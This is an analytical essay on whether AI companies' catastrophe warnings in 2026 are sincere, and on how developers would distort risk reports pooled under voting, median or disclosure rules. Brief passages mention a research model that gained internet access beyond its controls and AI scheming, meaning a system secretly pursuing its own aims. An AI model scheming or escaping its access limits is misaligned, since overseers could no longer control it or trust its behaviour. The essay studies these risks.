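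Amodei's earlier statements are good evidence that his fear is real and that he wanted coordination long before Anthropic could profit from it. They are weaker evidence about the call to slow down. Amodei writes that a pause made little sense to him when others proposed one in 2023, because the models were too primitive to learn much from. He changed his mind after a summer of accelerating progress and a serious incident. By then Anthropic had also become one of the leaders, and a pause is most attractive to a leader. Because these changes happened together, his earlier statements can't be used to tell how much each one influenced him.

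Past statements about risk don't show whether a current estimate is inflated. Someone who believed for a decade that the risk was 5% could still report 15% once a higher figure became useful.

### Researchers with nothing to sell

Alexander's remaining argument is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or disempower it just as permanently and severely, and 72% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more.

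Two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the method behind current AI, have warned about its dangers. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to do so, and put the chance of destruction between 10% and 50%. Yoshua Bengio, an academic, also turned to activism. The third, Yann LeCun, isn't worried, and runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Anyone who discounts the developers' warnings because of their financial stake should discount LeCun's reassurance for the same reason.

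These figures make it very hard to argue that the companies invented the danger, but they are less useful for judging whether the companies exaggerate it. The low end of Amodei's 10% to 25% estimate is about the level that half the surveyed researchers met or exceeded, and his range is two to five times the 5% median in the survey discussed earlier. But answers in that survey varied so widely that almost any figure an executive might choose would be close to what some researchers gave. Comparison with expert opinion can therefore identify exaggeration by a developer that reports 95%, but it is little help in detecting one that raises its estimate from 8% to 16%.

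The survey also predates the events of 2026. Researchers who want more safety research do not necessarily support an industry-wide pause, let alone an exemption from antitrust law.

### What the companies gave up

The most informative evidence should come from what the companies did at their own expense, rather than from what they said. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). No rival had to stop with it. On 18 August, almost a month before Amodei's essay, it had also announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, training in which models improve by trial and error, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026).

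A company that saw danger only as a marketing theme would probably have repaired the leak and kept training, so the September pause deserves some weight, but not a great deal. OpenAI had just lost control of a model's internet access and had good reasons to stop regardless of what it thought about extinction. A spokesperson also mentioned the pause when the Associated Press asked about the company's motives, so it had some value as publicity. And the pause lasted eleven days, which is 3% of the one extra year that Amodei describes as the low end of what he wants.

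The magazine Reason objects that companies worried about the pace of development could slow down on their own. Both a sincere company and a cynical one would have commercial reasons to refuse, as the example of the truce showed. But in Gan's model of three racing laboratories, one laboratory that slowed alone still achieved 27% of the safety that a common rule would bring. An executive who expects a catastrophe within a few years should therefore be tempted to slow down alone, unless he also believes that his more reckless rivals would then win.

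Anthropic has given up less for its position than OpenAI did in September. Opening its offices to evaluators is a concession, since they may find and report embarrassing things, but it does not slow the company's work. Karpf notes that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". The company sold about $81 billion of shares on 19 November, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), and much of that money can buy computing power. Delaying the sale would have been good evidence that the company's warnings were sincere. Still, a leader who thought his own company was the most careful would also have raised the money, to avoid leaving frontier development to less careful competitors.

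Cowen regards spending on computing power as the best guide to what the companies expect, and he finds that investment has continued and even intensified amid talk of a pause. Companies plotting to end a ruinous spending race should be cutting their orders, and so should companies that sincerely expected a coordinated slowdown. Some of the chips will serve existing customers, and some contracts predate September. Even so, the spending looks like that of companies that would accept a coordinated slowdown but don't expect one.

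Individuals have made larger sacrifices than companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic, which he accused of "gambling with our lives". People like them support the executives' claim that the danger is serious, but they left because they could not endorse the companies' response to it.

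The sharpest criticism of Anthropic's conduct came from people who mostly share that view, joined by some who do not. On 18 November, the day before the share sale, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It criticised Anthropic for warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited its decision in February to drop its promise to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark among the signers, who ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster progress. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signers by 24 November.

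The statement's signatories accuse Anthropic of acting against its own warnings. Such a mismatch could mean either that the warnings are exaggerated or that they are accurate and the company is reckless. The safety researchers who signed are very unlikely to have meant the first. The thousand signatures show that many informed people find Anthropic's words and actions hard to reconcile, but not which explanation is correct.

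### Public advocacy and a report to a pool

No public evidence shows that any executive described more danger in September than he believed in. There is strong evidence that Amodei in particular fears the technology, and also that a coordinated slowdown would benefit his company. A warning can be both sincere and self-serving, so the executives' sincerity does not justify letting them choose the remedy.

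The warnings are also a poor guide to how the developers would behave in a pool. Amodei wrote an essay for the public and legislators about the technology as a whole, and asked for a delay that would bind everyone. He did not have to give a probability for any particular model, and no group was ready to stop Anthropic if he gave a high one. The incentives described earlier would lead a developer in Anthropic's position to stress the danger of the technology and play down the danger of its own next release.

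Eight weeks after the essay, Anthropic published its safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, which rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from the model as low, according to Help Net Security. The essay's warning and this rating may both be honest and correct, since an unsafe race can produce a fairly safe model. A pool would have to judge the model itself, so it would need the tests behind the rating.

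## What happens to biased reports once they are combined?

If some developers overstate risk and others understate it, their errors cancel only by luck, because the result depends on how much each developer distorts its report and on how the group combines the reports.

### Do opposite biases cancel?

Suppose five developers believe that the risk is 2%, 3%, 4%, 6% and 10%, and the group threshold is 5%. The group could combine their reports by taking the mean, the median (the middle report) or the geometric mean of odds. The last method turns each probability into odds (4% becomes 4 to 96), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability.

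| Reports | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 5.0% | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| The 10% developer reports 60% | 15.0% | 4.0% | 7.1% |
| The 4% developer reports 0.01% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Both of these at once | 14.2% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| All five halve their reports | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.1% |

Even when every developer reports honestly, the mean leads to a delay and the other two rules lead to a release. Developers therefore have a reason to argue about which rule to use before anyone files a report.

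When one developer exaggerates the risk and another plays it down, the mean rises to almost three times its honest value, while the geometric mean of odds falls by about half. The mean responds to changes in percentage points. A developer that believes 4% can lower its report by at most four points, which takes 0.8 points off the mean, while the developer that believes 10% can raise its report by up to 90 points. The geometric mean responds to ratios, and going from 4% to 0.01% divides the odds by more than 400. To offset that, the developer that believes 10% would have to report about 98%, which few people would take seriously, although a report of 0.01% sounds like an ordinary claim of safety.

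If all five developers report half the risk they believe exists, every rule for combining the reports gives too low an estimate. The group cannot detect this from the numbers, because five honest developers with lower estimates would submit the same reports. A shared bias is most likely when a delay would cost every developer income without protecting anyone's lead. A group that knew about the halving could double each report, but developers that expected the doubling would report a quarter of what they believed.

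### Votes, vetoes and the group threshold

Suppose a member supports stopping a release by reporting a risk of at least 5%. If any one member can stop the release, the highest report determines the outcome, which gives rivals a reason to overstate. A rival can force a hold by reporting 5%, while an understatement can prevent one only if every other member also reports less than 5%. If stopping a release requires unanimity, the lowest report determines the outcome, and the developer whose model is under review can prevent a hold by understating the risk at 4.9%.

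A majority vote protects the group against isolated cases of self-interest for the same reason it protects against the honest errors behind the unilateralist's curse. The protection fails if three of the five members share the same interest.

The median of five reports reaches 5% exactly when at least three members report 5% or more, so it works like a majority vote. It gives the developer that believes 10% no reason to say 60%. But any one of the developers that believe 2%, 3% or 4% can turn a release into a delay by reporting 5%. In this example, a single exaggerator cannot raise the median above 6%, two can raise it to 10%, and three can set it to any value.

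With a hard threshold, a small exaggeration can be enough to trigger a three-month delay. If each developer only wanted the pooled figure to be as close as possible to its own estimate, honesty would be its best policy under a median. But a developer that wants a delay cares only about which side of 5% the median falls on, and a one-point exaggeration is much harder to challenge than a report of 60%. The group could weaken this temptation by increasing the required testing gradually with the pooled figure, so that one extra point added a few days of delay instead of three months.

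### What a listener can learn from an interested speaker

A group that expects bias will not take reports at face value. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a listener can still learn from a better-informed speaker who faces no direct penalty for misreporting.

A standard example uses a scale from 0 to 1, which could measure how strict the safeguards on a rival's model ought to be. Every value is equally likely, and only the speaker knows the true one. The listener chooses a level of strictness, and its loss is the squared distance between its choice and the true value. The speaker's loss is calculated the same way, except that its preferred level is 0.1 stricter than the true value.

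The speaker cannot credibly report exact values here. If the listener believed them, a speaker who knew that the value was 0.5 would report 0.6. If the listener subtracted 0.1 from every report, the speaker would add 0.2. The speaker can credibly convey at most whether the value is below or above 0.3. On hearing "below 0.3", the listener chooses 0.15, the middle of that range, and on hearing "above 0.3" it chooses 0.65. A speaker who knows that the value is exactly 0.3 wants the listener to choose 0.4, which is equally far from both choices. The speaker prefers 0.15 at any lower value and 0.65 at any higher value, so it has no reason to lie about the range.

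The dividing point is 0.5 minus twice the bias. At a bias of 0.25 it reaches zero, so the lower range disappears and the speaker can convey nothing. Smaller biases allow finer statements, with three possible ranges at a bias of 0.05 and seven at 0.01. Crawford and Sobel proved that, under quite general conditions, the speaker in effect reports only which range contains the truth.

In the example with a bias of 0.1, the listener's average squared error is 0.083 if it hears nothing and 0.031 if it hears which range applies. Letting the speaker choose would reduce the error to 0.01. A group might therefore do better to let a mildly biased developer set the safeguards than to act on its vague reports. The advantage disappears once the bias exceeds about 0.29, and a group rarely knows how large the bias is.

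A speaker with a reason to overstate risk conveys more when it is reassuring, because "below 0.3" covers a narrower range than "above 0.3". If the speaker has an equally strong reason to understate risk, the dividing point moves to 0.7 and the alarming message conveys more.

The same reasoning applies to the leader and laggard whose private thresholds appeared earlier. Suppose that each knows the risk and asks for the outcome it prefers, and that the group threshold is 5%. The laggard wants a hold on the leader at any level of risk, so the group learns nothing from its request. The leader would accept a hold only if the risk were above 12%, so its consent would show that the risk exceeds the group threshold. If the leader refuses, the group learns only that the risk is no higher than 12%, which could still be above or below 5%.

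For an industry-wide pause, the leader's private threshold was 1% and the laggard's was 7%. If the leader opposes the pause, the risk must be below 1%, and if the laggard supports it, the risk must be above 7%. If the leader wants the pause and the laggard doesn't, the risk is between 1% and 7%, so the group cannot tell whether it has reached 5%.

People are somewhat more honest than the theory predicts. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* describes laboratory tests of Crawford and Sobel's model. As predicted, speakers conveyed less as their interests diverged from the listener's, but their messages consistently revealed more than they would have if everyone had acted strategically. That fits the reluctance to lie in the die-rolling experiments described earlier. However, the participants were not representing a company with a product to launch, so the extra honesty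 may not fully carry over to AI developers.

### More than one speaker

Whether combining reports from several developers helps depends on the direction of their biases. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) study a decision maker who consults two experts in turn. They find that consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, while consulting both always helps if their biases are opposite. Even with opposite biases, one round of statements never reveals everything, but a longer debate with rebuttals can.

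For a targeted hold, this is a reason to hear both the leader and a laggard, and to let the leader answer the laggard's claims. For a pause that every developer opposes, a fifth company's assurance adds little once four have given theirs. But the experts in this model all know the same facts, whereas actual developers have different evidence and make different honest mistakes. A larger pool can therefore still reduce those mistakes, even when its members share a bias.

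Asking about several matters at once can help more. In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Battaglini (2002) shows that when there is more than one dimension of uncertainty, a listener can generally learn the whole truth from two or more speakers, however large the conflict of interest. The listener does this by relying on each speaker only where its interests match the listener's.

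Suppose a group wants to know how dangerous a new training method is for both cyberattacks and biological weapons. One developer earns its money from security firms and would play down the cyber danger, but has no stake in the answer on biology. Another sells to drug makers and would play down only the biological danger. If both have studied both dangers, the group can ask the first developer about biology and the second about cyberattacks, and neither gains by lying. If a developer has a stake in both answers, the group may still be able to find a mixture of the two questions on which that developer is neutral.

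Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested a simple version with two questions, each with two possible answers. Listeners learned more from two speakers than from one. How much they learned depended partly on whether a speaker's interests matched the listener's on a given question, and on how many messages the speakers could choose from.

Whoever ran a real pool would struggle to find the neutral questions, because they would need to know what each developer stood to gain, and that changes with launch dates, contracts and the order of the race. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, analyse a listener who is unsure of both the direction and the size of the speakers' biases, and who can choose only from a limited set of policies. In that setting, full honesty is not always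 achievable. A developer may also have a stake in its answers on both biology and cyberattacks, if an alarming answer on either would delay the same model.

### Facts that a rival can check

Cheap talk is the worst case. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. A developer that shares a test log that others can authenticate is close to verifiable disclosure, since it chooses whether to show the log but not its contents.

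Withholding a bad result can fail to hide it. Suppose a leader's test is equally likely to show a risk of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% or 5%, and the group knows that the leader has run it. If leaders always stayed silent, the group would assume the average, 3%, so a leader with a result of 1% or 2% would publish. The group would then assume an average of 4% for silent leaders, so a leader with 3% would publish too. A leader with 4% would then publish for the same reason. Only a leader with 5% would gain nothing by publishing, so the group could infer that result from its silence.

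This chain breaks if the group can't tell whether the leader ran the test. If there is an even chance that no result exists, a leader that has found a risk of 4% or 5% can stay silent and be mistaken for one that hasn't tested. The group would then estimate a silent leader's risk at about 3.4% on average. For this pressure to work, the pool has to require developers to run the test as well as report the result.

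A rival with the opposite interest can restore full disclosure. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) shows that the full truth comes out if, whatever the facts are, at least one informed party wants them known. A leading developer would publish the reassuring results and a lagging one the alarming results, so the group could learn the truth without either being impartial.

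This describes a dispute about an open-weight model well, because any competitor can download and test the model. It fits a released closed model fairly well. It fails for an unreleased model, because the laggard has no access to it and so cannot produce the alarming result it would gladly publish. It can also fail for an industry-wide pause. If every developer holding evidence of a shared danger expects to lose from the pause, nobody in the pool wants the evidence known.

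Adding parties does not always help the listener, even when nobody can lie. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that when concealing or falsifying information is costly, under some conditions each party reveals more if the others do. When disclosure is costly, however, each may reveal less if the others reveal more, and an additional speaker can leave the listener worse off.

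Disclosure would put AI developers at risk, since a test log can expose trade secrets, help attackers or become evidence in a lawsuit. If two companies know of a weakness in a common training method, each may leave the other to report it. A pool could make such silence less likely by protecting confidential evidence and punishing concealment.

The theorem behind these results also suggests that developers who sincerely disagree about the risk could still agree on more testing. When two people start with different beliefs, each expects better evidence to move the other, on average, towards his own starting view. If one developer sincerely believes the risk is 10% and another believes it is 2%, each should therefore expect a good test to help persuade the other. A developer that resists the test may not believe its own estimate, though it could also be protecting a secret or saving money.

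### Warnings that look like tactics

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, describes two competing AI labs, each with a private system for detecting danger early. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

The labs set their risk thresholds for acting too high because they fear losing their position in the race, so even a compelling warning fails to start coordinated safety work. The paper calls this a "hysteresis trap", after the tendency of some systems to stay in their old state when conditions change. As an invented example, suppose each of two labs would begin the work at a risk of 5% if it were sure the other would follow, but waits until 15% because it is not sure. If a warning convinces both that the risk is 10%, neither begins.

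Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, show how two firms can keep racing even when both know how large the danger is. As in their model described earlier, a disaster ends both firms' profits. A firm that stops keeps earning from the technology it already has. Once the danger is high enough, each firm prefers to stop if and only if the other does.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because whichever stops first knows that its rival will follow. If they find out slowly enough, both may race until disaster. The outcome also depends on how much each firm trusts that its rival is not a "crazy type" that will never stop. If trust is low, disaster is certain in every equilibrium. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may either stop immediately or race to disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

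When two firms trust each other moderately, faster detection can destroy the equilibrium in which both stop at once, because it tempts each to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Speeding up detection further restores that equilibrium. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei both favoured a pause that every competitor joined, but Amodei doubted that they could enforce one, and even a perfectly honest pooled estimate would not have removed that doubt.

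A small disaster might not remove the bias. Tan argues that such a "warning shot" would change little in a winner-takes-all race, even if it convinced developers that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought. The warning shot would have to be severe enough to change what developers stood to gain or lose, for example by leading governments to make them liable for the harm.

The other main result in the ICML paper is that if a lab discloses selectively to make a warning seem more severe, it can undermine its rival's trust in any evidence the two share. The rival may then suspect that a true warning exaggerates the risk and refuse to act on it.

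A rival that suspects a lab of reporting only its alarming results will discount them, even if the lab ran a single test and reported it honestly. Suppose a test raises an alarm for 50% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and the rival initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain model is dangerous. One alarm from a test chosen in advance raises that estimate to 36%. But if the rival assumes the lab ran ten such independent tests and showed only one that raised an alarm, its estimate rises only to 15%, because at least one of the ten would raise an alarm for 65% of safe models and nearly all dangerous ones.

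The developers' warnings of September 2026 met this kind of suspicion. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that early that month OpenAI announced it had built an "automated research intern" and raised serious unresolved safety questions about such systems. Two days later it revealed that an unreleased model had solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. The article also quotes a New York politician complaining that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. A competitor has little reason to accept such warnings without seeing the evidence.

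According to the ICML paper, a warning is most credible when the rival receiving it is close to verifying the evidence for itself, because the rival would soon discover any exaggeration. In a race, the rival best able to reproduce a leader's result is often the one just behind it. A leader with a narrow lead has the most to lose from a hold, so it may be least willing to warn others about its own model when they would be most likely to believe it. Embedded evaluators could help, since they can check the evidence without having a competing model.

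The paper also examines how well current early warning systems resist strategic manipulation. It offers a simplified procedure for scoring warnings, based on a published safety case for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims.

Committing to disclosure before the results arrive can limit selective reporting. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes something similar for research claims. Third parties would have to reproduce or try to break a fixed share of the more important claims, chosen by lottery. A committee would also record what each developer withheld, why, who could see it and when to reconsider the restriction. These measures cannot guarantee honesty, but they make evasion visible and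 damaging to the developer. In a pool, they would let a rival see whether an alarm came from the only test a developer ran or from one of ten.

### Reputation and a catastrophe that happens once

A developer that reports to the same group every quarter also has to consider whether the group will believe it next time. Suppose a false report is worth 10 to the developer today, being trusted is worth 2 in every later quarter, and each quarter there is a 90% chance that the pool continues to the next. The expected value of future trust is 18, which is more than 10, so the developer would tell the truth if the group were certain to discover the lie.

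But the lie benefits the developer unless the chance of discovery is above about 56%. If a developer hides a 3% risk of catastrophe and only the catastrophe would expose the lie, the chance of discovery is 3% and the expected loss of trust is about half a point. Even that estimate may be too high, because a large enough catastrophe could also destroy the pool and the companies in it, leaving nobody to withdraw their trust.

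Audits can raise the chance of discovery. If the group audits one report in five and always catches the lie when it does, the expected loss from lying is 3.6, still well below the gain of 10. To deter lying, the group would have to add a penalty of more than 32 for each lie it caught. It could justify only a much smaller penalty if an audit found a defensible choice of method rather than a plain falsehood.

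The group could instead judge developers on smaller events that happen more often. This works well for something like the success rate of jailbreaks, where a few hundred attempts can distinguish 10% from 20%. It takes longer for serious incidents. If a developer reports a 2% chance of one each quarter and the true chance is 4%, the group still has a 36% chance of seeing no incident in 25 quarters, compared with 60% if the report were accurate. A clean record after more than six years would therefore be only weak evidence of honesty.

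A developer that is accurate on small matters may still be dishonest about a large one. It could report jailbreak rates correctly for years because those rates rarely delay a launch, then use the trust it had earned to understate the one risk that would. The more the group relied on its record, the more the developer would gain from that false report.

A developer may also adjust its report to look competent. If the other members all expect a risk of about 4%, a company whose tests point to 15% may report 6% for fear that the others will blame its methods. If several companies with the same unusual finding did this, their reports would agree closely, at around 4% to 6%, even though each of these companies had private evidence of a much higher risk. Collecting the reports before anyone sees the others' figures would help only partly, because the companies could still guess what the others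 expected.

How long developers will deal with each other also matters. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists conditions that make cooperation between developers easier, including high trust, limited losses for a company that cooperates when others don't, and large shared losses if nobody cooperates. It also points out that most discussion assumes an AI race with a finish line, whereas developers might compete indefinitely to stay ahead. An endless race would give a good reputation more time to benefit a developer. But the paper cites research suggesting that such races tend to end with one company dominating, and a company that expects to dominate needs its rivals' trust less.

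A developer that expects superintelligence within two years has about eight quarterly reports left to file. It may tell the truth in the early ones so that the group keeps trusting it. The eighth would cover its most dangerous system, but by then the developer would have no later reports for which it needs that trust.
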